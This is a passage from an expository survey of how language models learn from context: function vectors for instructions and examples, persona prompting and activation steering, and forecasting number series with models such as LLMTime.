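where ā₁ is the average output of the best head, and so on down to the twentieth. To test the vector, the researcher adds it to the last token's list about a third of the way through the layers, on a prompt such as "Q: Egypt A:" with nothing in front. If the model now answers "Cairo", the vector has supplied the task that the prompt left out.

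The model doesn't seem to maintain this pattern throughout the prompt. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) also extracted function vectors at other tokens, and found that effective ones tended to appear only at the colons just before an answer.

### Two vectors for one task

Davidson and colleagues adapted the method to instructions. Their prompts had no answers to shuffle, so they replaced each instruction with text that gave no information about the task. The replacements were sentences from Wikipedia, strings of random tokens and instructions for other tasks, roughly matched to the original instruction in length or in the probability the model assigned to it.

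With the adapted method, adding an instruction vector raised the best models' accuracy on bare questions from below 20% to above 50%. An actual instruction gave the two post-trained Llama 3 models in the table about 84%, so the vector recovers a good part of the effect, but not all. Demonstration vectors did better still on shuffled demonstrations.

Mostly different heads produced the two vectors, but the two sets of heads are related. The top 20 heads for each vector had seven in common in the 3B Llama models and four in the 8B models, and post-training didn't change either number. Two random sets of 20 would share an average of 0.6 heads in the 3B model, which has 672 heads, and 0.4 in the 8B model, which has 1,024. The real overlap is about ten times what chance would give.

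Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either one alone, which suggests that they carry different information. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice. For some models and tests this worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from the stronger intervention. But the doubled vector did comparatively worse on the other kind of prompt, so the stronger intervention probably doesn't explain all of the benefit.

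Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, selecting attention heads with one kind of prompt and recording their average outputs with the other. Combining heads selected with instructions and outputs recorded with demonstrations mostly lost less accuracy than the reverse. They conclude that learning from demonstrations may be the more basic ability, with instructions using heads that play a minor part in it.

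The scores of individual heads support this conclusion less than they first appear to. In the base 8B model, the instruction heads score 0.0031 on average when the prompt contains demonstrations, while the demonstration heads score only 0.0010 when it contains an instruction. But the top heads score much higher with demonstrations in any case. The top demonstration heads average 0.0136 on prompts with demonstrations, and the top instruction heads average 0.0028 on prompts with instructions. The instruction heads therefore reach 23% of the top score with demonstrations, while the demonstration heads reach 33% of the top score with instructions, which reverses the order. The same reversal occurs in the other three Llama 3 models for which Davidson and colleagues report these scores. They reply to a related worry by pointing out that the median head scores higher with instructions, but the median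 is about 0.00001 at most, which seems too small to tell us much. The accuracy results still favour their reading, but the head scores add little support.

Post-training has a clearer effect on the instruction vectors themselves. In OLMo 2, the vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning, where a model trains on written answers, and again after training on preferences between answers. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. Vectors from post-trained models also worked in several base models nearly as well as in the models they came from, though not in the Llama 3.2 base models. A base model can therefore use such a vector even if it doesn't produce a good one itself.

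Yet OLMo 2's accuracy with real instructions rose only from 82% before post-training to 84% after it. If the vector improved a good deal while accuracy barely changed, the base model must have been following instructions partly through a mechanism that the vector doesn't capture.

### Switching off one ability

Function vectors test whether heads are enough to make a model perform a task, while removing heads tests whether the model needs them. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a gate, so a gate near 0 switches its head off. Only the gates are trained, and the model's weights stay fixed. One version searches for gates that impair performance when a task is presented one way but not when it is presented another way.

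On turning singular nouns into plurals, Nam and colleagues could reduce accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0% while accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%. But gates that reduced accuracy with examples from 98% to 0% also reduced accuracy with instructions to 21%. They conclude that the two abilities rely on separable mechanisms. For this task, the results are convincing in only one direction. The model could still learn from examples when its instruction following was disabled, but it mostly couldn't follow instructions when its learning from examples was disabled. This fits Davidson and colleagues' view that demonstrations are more basic.

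Another result from the same paper should make anyone cautious about counting heads. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates for a single set of syntax problems ten times, from different random starting points. In each of four models, roughly 70% of heads helped in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% helped in all ten. The network evidently contains many overlapping sets of heads that can do the same job. If one task can yield such different sets, then different sets for instructions and examples don't by themselves establish two abilities. (Davidson and colleagues' top heads were steadier, changing little with the length of the instruction or the choice of meaningless text, so the problem is less serious for them.)

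### The format may be responsible

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) raise a more specific doubt in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They extracted function vectors for seven relations, including opposites and past tenses, from three kinds of few-shot prompt: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. Although all three teach by example, vectors for the same relation pointed in nearly unrelated directions when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice.

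The problem was that the vectors contained the layout and language of the answer as well as the relation. In one test, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed English opposites with translations into French, ending with the word "salty". Without intervention, the model favoured the French translation. Adding a vector for opposites taken from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector taken from French examples instead raised the probability of French opposites, and the one from multiple-choice examples mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points.

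An instruction and a list of demonstrations differ in layout at least as much as an open question and a multiple-choice one do. Their function vectors would therefore probably differ even if the model understood the task the same way in both cases.

Opiełka and colleagues found a more stable representation by selecting heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format, and summing those outputs instead. The resulting "concept vectors" raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever of the three sources they came from. But these heads barely overlapped with the function-vector heads, and the concept vectors usually had a weaker effect on the model's answers. The model therefore has a fairly abstract pattern for "opposite", but that pattern isn't the main driver of its answer in a few-shot prompt.

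### Heads that name the task

The strongest evidence that following instructions and learning from examples share machinery comes from *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers translated each attention head's output into the tokens it would favour if that output went straight to the model's final step. Some heads favoured words for the task itself. On capital-city prompts, one head's top tokens were variants of "cities", both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after a list of countries with their capitals. On prompts asking who makes a product, the same head favoured "companies".

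Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads across 17 tasks. The researchers copied the heads' average outputs into prompts that gave no task, such as "Japan:", and scaled them up. Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming the country's currency, did not. These heads also seem to explain some failures. Prompts with more examples usually activated more lexical heads and produced higher accuracy, and strengthening the heads corrected some wrong answers.

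This 73% isn't directly comparable with Davidson and colleagues' four heads out of twenty, because the heads were selected differently. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by how much they changed the answer. Yang and colleagues selected heads that had a word for the task among their top ten tokens on at least a tenth of the prompts. A head could meet this loose criterion without being important. The copied outputs accounted for as little as 10% of performance on some tasks and as much as 90% on others, so how much processing the two kinds of prompt share seems to depend heavily on the task. Yang and colleagues also chose tasks with simple names. A head's top tokens can include "opposite", but it is less clear which token would identify a task like "shorten this without changing its legal meaning".

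### How examples build a task

Two studies from 2026 follow the few-shot route in more detail, which helps to show what an instruction could and couldn't have in common with it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how several demonstrations produce one function vector. They blocked the last token's access to all but one demonstration, extracted a vector, and repeated this for each demonstration in turn. The vector for the full prompt was close to a weighted sum:

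v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where v₁ is the vector from the first demonstration alone and w₁ its weight. In Gemma 2 2B, the main model in the study, the sum and the real vector had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The sum also recovered most of the real vector's effect on answers.

The weight each demonstration receives depends on what the other demonstrations show. In a past-tense task, `cut->cut` is compatible with copying the word, whereas `walk->walked` is not. When three of ten demonstrations were unambiguous, those three received 32% of the relevant heads' attention to the demonstrations if the researchers prevented the demonstrations from influencing one another, and 61% if they allowed it. The model therefore gives more weight to the demonstrations that make the task clear, rather than averaging them all equally.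 This happens more through the weights that heads assign than through changes in the information they pass on.

If demonstrations add up in this way, an instruction might contribute one more term to the sum. Wang and colleagues say their account might help explain Davidson and colleagues' result with combined vectors, but they describe the link as suggestive, and their experiments contain no instructions.

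Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, worked out a fuller mechanism for one narrow task in three base models with three to four billion parameters. Their prompts label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" after a sentence about a pleasant evening and "bar" after one about a bad meal. The model could not have learned that pairing in training, so it must come from the prompt.

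About twenty heads in the middle layers store the type of each sentence, pleasant or unpleasant, in the label token that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in later layers compare its type with the stored types and copy the labels that match. These later heads are related to induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. To check this, Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with one of the opposite type but kept its label, which shifted the answer by 2.87 nats. Transferring only the part of the label tokens that heads use for matching from the altered prompt into the original reproduced 2.35 of those nats. When they exchanged the labels instead, the part that heads copy carried the effect.

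Two further parts regulate the lookup. The first is a signal that some label has appeared more than once. Without it, the matching heads attend to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. Consistent with this, the models picked the right label only about 20% of the time after one demonstration of each type, but 96% after six. The second is a group of about two dozen heads that suppress the most recent label. Removing them raises the model's average confidence in the right answer, but also biases it towards whichever label came last.

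Post-training for instructions left this circuit in place and made its output stronger. Gao and Gao took 189 heads identified in the base version of Qwen3 4B and kept only those, along with a few late non-attention components, when the post-trained version processed the final token. With ordinary words as labels, the model retained 79% of the part of its preference that came from the demonstrations.

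Gao and Gao explicitly exclude instructions from their account, and the circuit might not carry over to them. "Write foo for a good experience and bar for a bad one" gives the same rule, but it contains no labelled sentences for the memory to store, and neither label appears twice. A model that follows this instruction has to connect "foo" with good experiences in some other way, at least at the start.

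### One ability or two?

How similar the two processes are depends on the stage. In a few-shot prompt, the model has to compare examples to identify the task, whereas an instruction names it. Yang and colleagues expect this stage to differ considerably. For example, only few-shot prompts need Gao and Gao's memory of labelled sentences. Once the model has some internal pattern for the task, the two processes partly overlap, by an amount that varies with the task and how the overlap is counted. The last stage, retrieving an answer such as "Cairo" for the capital of Egypt, looks the most alike. Yang and colleagues found that the two kinds of prompt also share heads that fetch the answer, and a model probably doesn't store the same capitals separately for each kind.

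Following an instruction and learning from examples therefore partly overlap. They are not fully separate, since they share more attention heads than chance would predict and disabling one ability can badly damage the other. But the model does not convert every prompt into the same representation of the task either, because function vectors keep traces of the prompt's format, and those from instructions have different effects from those from examples. Evidence beyond this is limited. Most of these experiments use models with eight billion parameters or fewer and tasks with one-word answers, and none examines how a model processes a long instruction with several conditions. Davidson and colleagues also note that their method didn't find a common representation, but that this doesn't prove none exists.

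The wide definition doesn't depend on which attention heads are involved, so these findings don't directly threaten it. They bear more on Lampinen and colleagues' suggestion that the different kinds of in-context learning may share machinery. There is now good evidence that instructions and examples share some. To show that this sharing matters for learning, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without one kind of prompt and measure the effect on the other. Post-training improved few-shot accuracy in Davidson and colleagues' models, which is consistent with such an effect, but without that control the gains could equally come from the extra training.

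## How does a model take on a role from its context?

A prompt can also convey a task by describing someone doing it. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) prompted GPT-3 for English translations by stating that a French phrase was provided, quoting it, and adding "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". This prompt had no demonstrations and, strictly speaking, no instruction. It described someone translating, and the model only had to continue the story.

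The table gives BLEU scores for two smaller versions of GPT-3, which probably had 6.7 and 13 billion parameters.

| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Brown and colleagues' format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |
| Only the labels "French:" and "English:", no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |

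The translator prompt beat ten demonstrations on both models, and Lampinen and colleagues cite this as evidence that a role can adapt a model without examples. But the role explains only part of the result. On the larger model, the two bare labels scored slightly higher without mentioning anyone. The few-shot scores were also suspiciously low. Brown and colleagues had reported 36.4 and 38.3 with 64 examples, well above any score in the table, and Reynolds and McDonell couldn't reproduce even the earlier one-example scores.

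Still, the word "masterful" might help a base model, because its training text includes work by bad translators as well as good ones. Reynolds and McDonell point out that the model's probabilities cover the ways any person might continue the prompt, so a prompt has to rule out unwanted continuations as well as allow the right one. To get thorough, simple explanations and frank corrections, they suggest writing the prompt as a conversation between a teacher and a student. A list of those demands might instead lead the model to write a comic scene in which the other speaker finds fault with everything and gets increasingly exasperated.

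### A character that the context narrows down

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, extend this idea to whole conversations. To turn a base model into a dialogue agent, a developer can place hidden text before the user's first message. This text introduces a character, such as a helpful assistant, and usually includes sample dialogue. The model continues the script, and the most plausible continuation is what that character would say next. As the conversation grows, it adds to the initial description of the character and can eventually override it.

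An actor studies a part in advance, but a language model doesn't settle on one character before it starts. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a performer in improvised theatre, and illustrate the difference with the game of 20 questions. A person who plays the game thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model that receives the request to "think of an object" produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, without having chosen any object. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then has the program generate that reply again, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers. (If the model first wrote its choice in a hidden note, it would have something to stick to, because the note would be part of the context.)

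Shanahan and colleagues suggest that, at every point, the context leaves a range of possible characters, some more probable than others, and each new line narrows the range. They are describing the model's behaviour, and take no position on whether the network represents the characters internally.

### Naming, describing and showing

A context can narrow the range of possible characters in three main ways. The shortest is to name the character. For example, Reynolds and McDonell suggest putting a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi instead of spelling out the criteria for a good answer. This works only if the model learned something about the name in training, though plain statements about the character can be enough. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses an experiment by Berglund and colleagues in which a model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement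 that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model saw no demonstrations of this, but it wrote in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

A description, such as "a patient tutor who never gives the answer away", works for characters without a famous name and is sometimes hard to tell apart from an ordinary instruction. The third method is to show the character's answers and let the model infer what kind of person would give them. In 2021, Askell and colleagues made a base model act as a rudimentary assistant by putting fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant in its prompt. Examples are the easiest to study quantitatively, because a researcher can add them one at a time.

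### Examples as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed a model up to 128 questions with a persona's answers filled in. In each one, the user asks whether a statement is something the model would say, and the reply is "Yes" or "No". One harmless persona believes that life has no meaning, so it accepts bleak statements and rejects hopeful ones. The researchers then added a new question and measured the probability that the model assigned to the persona's answer.

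They treat this probability as the model's degree of belief in a latent concept, here the persona. Let c be the hypothesis that the persona is answering, c′ the hypothesis that it isn't, and x the examples. Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first bracket is the prior odds on the persona, before any examples. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the examples are if the persona is answering.

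Suppose, with invented figures, that the prior odds of c against c′ are 1 to 1,000 and that every example is twice as probable under c as under c′. Each example then doubles the odds of c.

| Examples | Odds on the persona | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 0.256 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.024 | 51% |
| 12 | 4.096 | 80% |
| 15 | 32.8 | 97% |

Ten examples carry the persona just past even odds. The first five raise its probability by only three percentage points, while the next ten raise it by 94. Taking logarithms shows why the change looks abrupt although every example counts equally:

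log odds = ln(1/1,000) + N ln 2

Each of the N examples raises the log odds by the same 0.69. The S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)) converts the log odds to a probability. It is almost flat when the log odds are far from zero and steep when they are near it, so the behaviour barely changes until the two hypotheses are almost equally probable.

Real models don't give every example the same weight. Earlier studies found that a model's loss on the nth example falls towards a floor in proportion to n^(−α), and Bigelow and colleagues discount the evidence from each example at the same rate. If α is 0.3, the tenth example contributes about half as much as the first. Summing these contributions gives a total that grows roughly as N^(1−α), so

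log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log of the prior odds and γ sets the strength of the evidence. In the invented case, b is −6.9. If γ is ln 2, a single example still doubles the odds, but with α at 0.3 the model needs about 27 examples to reach even odds instead of ten.

### Steering the model from inside

The same equation can include activation steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to the model's internal activations, as with the function vectors in the previous section. To find the direction for a persona, Bigelow and colleagues recorded activations at the end of replies that matched the persona and replies that didn't, then took the difference between the two groups' averages. They multiplied this direction by a strength m and added it at a single layer while the model processed a prompt.

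If the network encodes its degree of belief along a straight line, a given push will shift the log odds by the same amount in any context. This gives the final form:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where a is the effect of one unit of steering. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the first term as a change to the prior, since it doesn't depend on the examples. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

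N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the invented case, steering that multiplies the prior odds by eight raises them from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 125. Without discounting, seven examples are then enough instead of ten. With α at 0.3, the number falls from about 27 to about 16. A small change in steering can therefore switch the model from one behaviour to the other if the context has already brought it close to the boundary.

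Calling this a change in the prior is partly a choice of description, because one fixed piece of extra evidence would also add a constant. Naming a role might provide such evidence, with a single phrase that greatly raises the odds. Bigelow and colleagues' experiments used examples rather than named roles, so they don't test this. But Marks and colleagues describe related work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found directions for traits such as sycophancy and could move a model along them with a system prompt, examples or further training.

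### How well the equation fits

For each model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and α to 725 combinations of context length and steering strength, averaging over 100 random sets of examples for each context length. They repeatedly left out some steering strengths, fitted the parameters to the rest and predicted the probabilities at the strengths they had left out. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over five personas. The correlation between predicted and actual crossing points N* was 0.97. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B gave similar results. The larger Llama 3.1 70B began to match the personas after only a few examples. Harmful personas followed the same pattern as harmless ones.

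The method was less accurate for traits that the models readily display, such as an interest in science or music, with a correlation of 0.87. It also worked for an ordinary few-shot task in which the researchers had swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. The correlation was 0.96, although the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas.

These high correlations overstate the equation's success, because many S-shaped curves with four adjustable numbers would fit data that start near 0 and end near 1. The test also used the equation to predict missing steering strengths for a persona it had already been fitted to, which is easier than predicting how many examples a new persona will need. It is more informative that the effects of examples and steering simply add up in log odds, which was not guaranteed. Even this holds only within limits, since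 very strong steering pushed the answers towards 50/50 however many examples the context contained, and steering had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini. The equation also describes averages over many contexts, not a model's response to one particular set of examples.

### Do expert roles make a model more accurate?

Putting the word "masterful" in a prompt helped GPT-3 with French, so "world-class physicist" might help a newer model with physics. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended giving models expert roles like this. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 198 very hard science questions, each asked 25 times with each prompt, no expert role was reliably better than no role. On 300 further questions in engineering, law and chemistry, only Gemini 2.0 Flash gained from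 expert roles, by about nine percentage points in one case.

Roles with little knowledge hurt accuracy more than expert roles helped it. Playing a layperson, a young child or a toddler lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the science questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did better as a young child. When assigned the role of an expert in the wrong subject, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in about 11 of every 25 trials, typically on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise.

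Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found somewhat better results for expert roles across nine open models and 27 tasks. The role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and how specialised the expert was. But giving the model irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, sometimes lowered its accuracy by almost 30 points.

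It makes sense that roles lower accuracy more easily than they raise it, because a model can hold back knowledge to play a toddler but doesn't gain any by playing a professor. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. Even in the role of a knowledgeable assistant, it may confidently name France as champions. Post-training has probably also made expert roles less useful, since a modern assistant's default character already tries to give correct answers. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of *Playing Pretend*, told Knowledge at Wharton that people expected personas to help a lot when language models first came out, but that personas matter less now.

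On open-ended requests, roles have larger effects and can change the substance of an answer as well as its tone. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took real requests in which users had assigned a role and made a matching version of each without the role. One request was for a method and code to detect, predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic way to predict sepsis. With the words "as a data scientist" included, it chose a technique for data with few positive cases and warned that the usual fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury.

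Across the study, ratings of expert depth rose by 8 to 20 points in six of the eight models and hardly changed in the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. Another language model gave these ratings, but human raters mostly agreed with it. With the roles, the share of responses that obeyed explicit constraints, such as an exact number of sentences, fell by 17 to 30 points in every model. A simulated user continued each conversation for several turns, so the paired conversations could diverge after the first request. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, a 2026 comparison using 1,140 open questions, reports a similar trade-off, with expert roles adding depth but reducing clarity.

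*The Impact of Role Design in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Rouzegar and Makrehchi, 2025) uses "role" to mean the system, user and assistant slots for messages in a chat, rather than an expert or character. In one comparison, Llama 2 13B classified film reviews as positive or negative. With no examples, it scored 91 out of 100 on F1, a measure of correct classification. With three solved examples in a single user message, it scored 64. With the same examples laid out as a conversation and the answers in the assistant's slot, it scored 93.

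This layout usually worked best with the models tested, which also included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. One explanation is that it presents the example answers as the assistant's own, so the model stays in character by answering the same way. Matching the examples can also lower scores. On one version of a maths test, GPT-3.5 scored 0.53 with a system instruction and no examples, but 0.24 when the conversation showed an assistant replying with single letters. The better answers on this test often included some reasoning, which the single-letter examples discouraged.

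### The default character

Modern assistants already have a character before the user assigns one. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role, using five different prompts per role. They averaged the activations over each role's answers to get one vector per role, then calculated the directions along which these vectors varied most.

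The main direction was similar in all three models, running from bards, ghosts and other theatrical characters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The assistant's default character was within about 3% of the full range from the evaluator end. Lu and colleagues also moved models along a closely related direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. When they told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it named its developer. After they steered it away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

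Much of this structure seems to predate post-training. The base version of Gemma 2 had almost the same main directions, though the researchers ran it on the post-trained model's answers rather than its own. They also steered two base models towards the assistant end and had them complete the phrase "My job is to". Steering made the completions describe supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often and a religious purpose less often. Pre-training apparently supplied the helpful human characters that post-training turned into an assistant.

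Marks and colleagues call this general view the persona selection model. In this view, a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite small slips as evidence, such as Claude writing about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans like sugar. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the view explains. They warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features formed later, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

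In Bigelow and colleagues' terms, post-training gives the default character high prior odds, which the context can still overcome. Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from that end, even though nobody had assigned another role.

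A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, which explained between 53% and 77% of the variation. The same messages explained only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. This drift doesn't look much like the slow accumulation of evidence in Bigelow and colleagues' equation. The two results may be compatible, since the latest message in a conversation partly reflects everything before it, and a list of consistent yes-or-no answers is much more uniform than a conversation. But no one has shown that the equation predicts how a character changes in an ordinary conversation.

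### Learning a role or selecting one

Reynolds and McDonell argued that few-shot examples often help a model locate a task it has already learned, and roles are an even clearer case. Ten yes-or-no answers contain at most ten bits of information, far too few to specify a personality. If a model can use them to predict a persona's opinion on a new question, it must have already learned which opinions tend to go together. The context therefore selects a persona whose details come almost entirely from the model's weights.

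The design of Bigelow and colleagues' experiments also favours selection. They chose behaviours that a capable model could already carry out but would rarely produce unprompted, and their equation compares two hypotheses that are both available from the start. The equation therefore can't describe a model constructing a new character. A good fit also doesn't prove that a model is only selecting, because the equation fitted the swapped labels almost as well as the personas.

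However, selection explains only part of what a model does in a role. Suppose a prompt introduces a lighthouse keeper called Oda who distrusts clocks and has a sister in Bergen. The model may have learned about many gruff, solitary characters in training, but the sister and the distrust of clocks can come only from the context. To stay in character, the model has to keep track of these facts and use them later, much as it would for an unfamiliar character in a story. Selecting a familiar kind of character and tracking new facts about it both count as in-context learning under the wide definition.

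To test how much a model learns about a particular person, beyond selecting a familiar type, researchers could show it the answers of someone whose opinions rarely occur together. A model that was only selecting a type would keep predicting the usual combinations of opinions, while the predictions of one that was learning about the person would come to fit the unusual combinations, including on questions the examples hadn't covered.

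## Can a language model continue a number series it has never seen?

A role prompt uses words to suggest what should come next. The series 60, 90, 75, 45, 70, 100, 85, 55, 80, 110, 95 has no words, but a person who studies it for a minute can make a good guess at the next number. The series also isn't separated into inputs and outputs. The 70 is both an answer to the numbers before it and an example for predicting the numbers after it. Lampinen and colleagues use such series to show that a model can learn complicated patterns from a context that doesn't divide neatly into demonstrations and a query.

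Forecasters call this zero-shot forecasting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses "zero-shot" to mean only that the model was not trained on the series in question. The model still has the series' earlier values as evidence, so the wide definition counts this as in-context learning.

### From numbers to text and back

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, treated forecasting as ordinary next-token prediction. Their method, LLMTime, needs no training and no instruction. Suppose a shop's sales over eleven quarters are (the figures are invented)

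2,400, 3,600, 3,000, 1,800, 2,800, 4,000, 3,400, 2,200, 3,200, 4,400, 3,800

Sales always dip in the fourth quarter, and each quarter's sales are 400 higher than a year earlier. The next value should therefore be 2,600.

LLMTime first divides every value by one near the top of the range, so that long numbers don't waste tokens. Here the 90th percentile is 4,000, so 2,400 becomes 0.60 and 4,400 becomes 1.10. Gruver and colleagues don't divide by the maximum because they want some numbers in the prompt to have an extra digit, which makes the model more likely to write values higher than any in the history. The program then keeps a fixed number of decimal places and drops the decimal point. With two places, this gives the series at the start of this section.

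The next step is to separate the digits. GPT-3's tokeniser splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can change the whole split, which makes arithmetic needlessly hard. LLMTime therefore puts a space between digits and a comma between time steps:

`6 0 , 9 0 , 7 5 , 4 5 , 7 0 , 1 0 0 , 8 5 , 5 5 , 8 0 , 1 1 0 , 9 5 ,`

LLaMA-2 already gives each digit its own token, and adding spaces made its forecasts worse.

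The program has the model continue this text about 20 times and takes the median at each time step as its forecast. If the median for the twelfth quarter is 65 and the middle 80% of the samples run from 61 to 70, multiplying by 40 gives a forecast of 2,600 with a range of 2,440 to 2,800.

The token probabilities also describe the forecast's uncertainty directly. If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.8 as the first digit and "5" a probability of 0.3 after it, then 65 has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, ignoring the comma that ends the number. The first digit sets a broad range and the second narrows it, so the forecast can take almost any shape. Unlike a single bell curve, it can have two separate peaks.

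To predict 65, the model has to look back four steps to 55 for the seasonal pattern and add 10 for the trend. Gruver and colleagues argue that language models are suited to each task separately, because they tend to repeat earlier sequences and can do simple arithmetic. Combining the two is harder. GPT-3 managed such combinations only sometimes, and GPT-4 did so more consistently.

### Early results

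Gruver and colleagues tested LLMTime on three collections containing 29 datasets. With GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 70B, it ranked first or second in each collection on mean absolute error, the average distance between the forecast and the true value. The other methods included ARIMA, a classical statistical method, and neural networks trained on the series being forecast. On one collection of eight series, LLMTime also beat these methods on measures that score the whole range of values in a forecast.

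One of those eight is a textbook series of monthly airline passenger numbers, which GPT-3 may well have seen in training. Gruver and colleagues therefore added datasets that could not have been in the training data, and LLMTime did well there too. They also generated noisy values of x + cos(x) and used a program to find formulas of varying complexity that fitted the first 70% of the values. GPT-3 gave the highest likelihood to continuations from formulas that fitted reasonably well and were not too complicated.

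Post-training seemed to make forecasts worse. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the same eight series, partly because its tokeniser made it hard to separate the digits. But the chat versions of LLaMA-2 were also generally worse than the base versions, even though both split digits the same way. Post-training can make a model's probabilities less reliable, and a forecast drawn from samples depends on those probabilities.

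LLMTime ranked near the top only briefly. Das, Faw and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Fine-Tuning for Time-Series Foundation Models*, compared its published forecasts with those of other models on 18 datasets. Their own TimesFM, a transformer pretrained on time series instead of text, did better than LLMTime, and so did an older neural network trained separately on each dataset.

### Removing the language model

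Other researchers built language models into larger forecasting systems. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) examined three of these systems: Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll. Each converts a series into vectors, passes them through GPT-2 or LLaMA, and uses a trained layer to turn the output into a forecast.

Tan and colleagues took three forecasting systems built on language models, Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll. They removed the language model, or replaced it with a single attention layer or transformer block, and trained what remained. Across 13 datasets and two measures of error, at least one of the three simpler versions beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. This count favours the simpler versions, since only one of the three had to win. Removal alone lowered Time-LLM's mean absolute error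 on eight datasets and raised it on five. Still, a component with billions of weights should help more than that. Starting the language model from random weights made no difference, so its training on text evidently wasn't helping.

The result applies to systems whose other layers train on the data they will forecast. Those layers can learn the daily or yearly pattern themselves, which leaves the language model little to add. In LLMTime, the language model does all the forecasting and learns about the series only from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test that method. Tan and colleagues don't claim that language models will never be useful for time series.

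*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes the evidence on language-model components as mixed. It warns that an experiment that removes the language model but also changes the preprocessing or the tuning budget tests a different system. Tan and colleagues left the rest of each design in place, so this objection applies less to their results.

### Series from known rules

Nobody knows the true rule behind a shop's sales. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, generated series from rules they did know, so they could compare LLaMA-2's probabilities for the next value with the correct ones, as one can for the coin of unknown bias. One of their rules was the logistic map,

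xₜ₊₁ = 3.9xₜ(1 − xₜ)

with a little random noise added to xₜ at each step. Without noise, 0.2 leads to 0.624 and 0.5 leads to 0.975. The series jumps about and never settles into a cycle.

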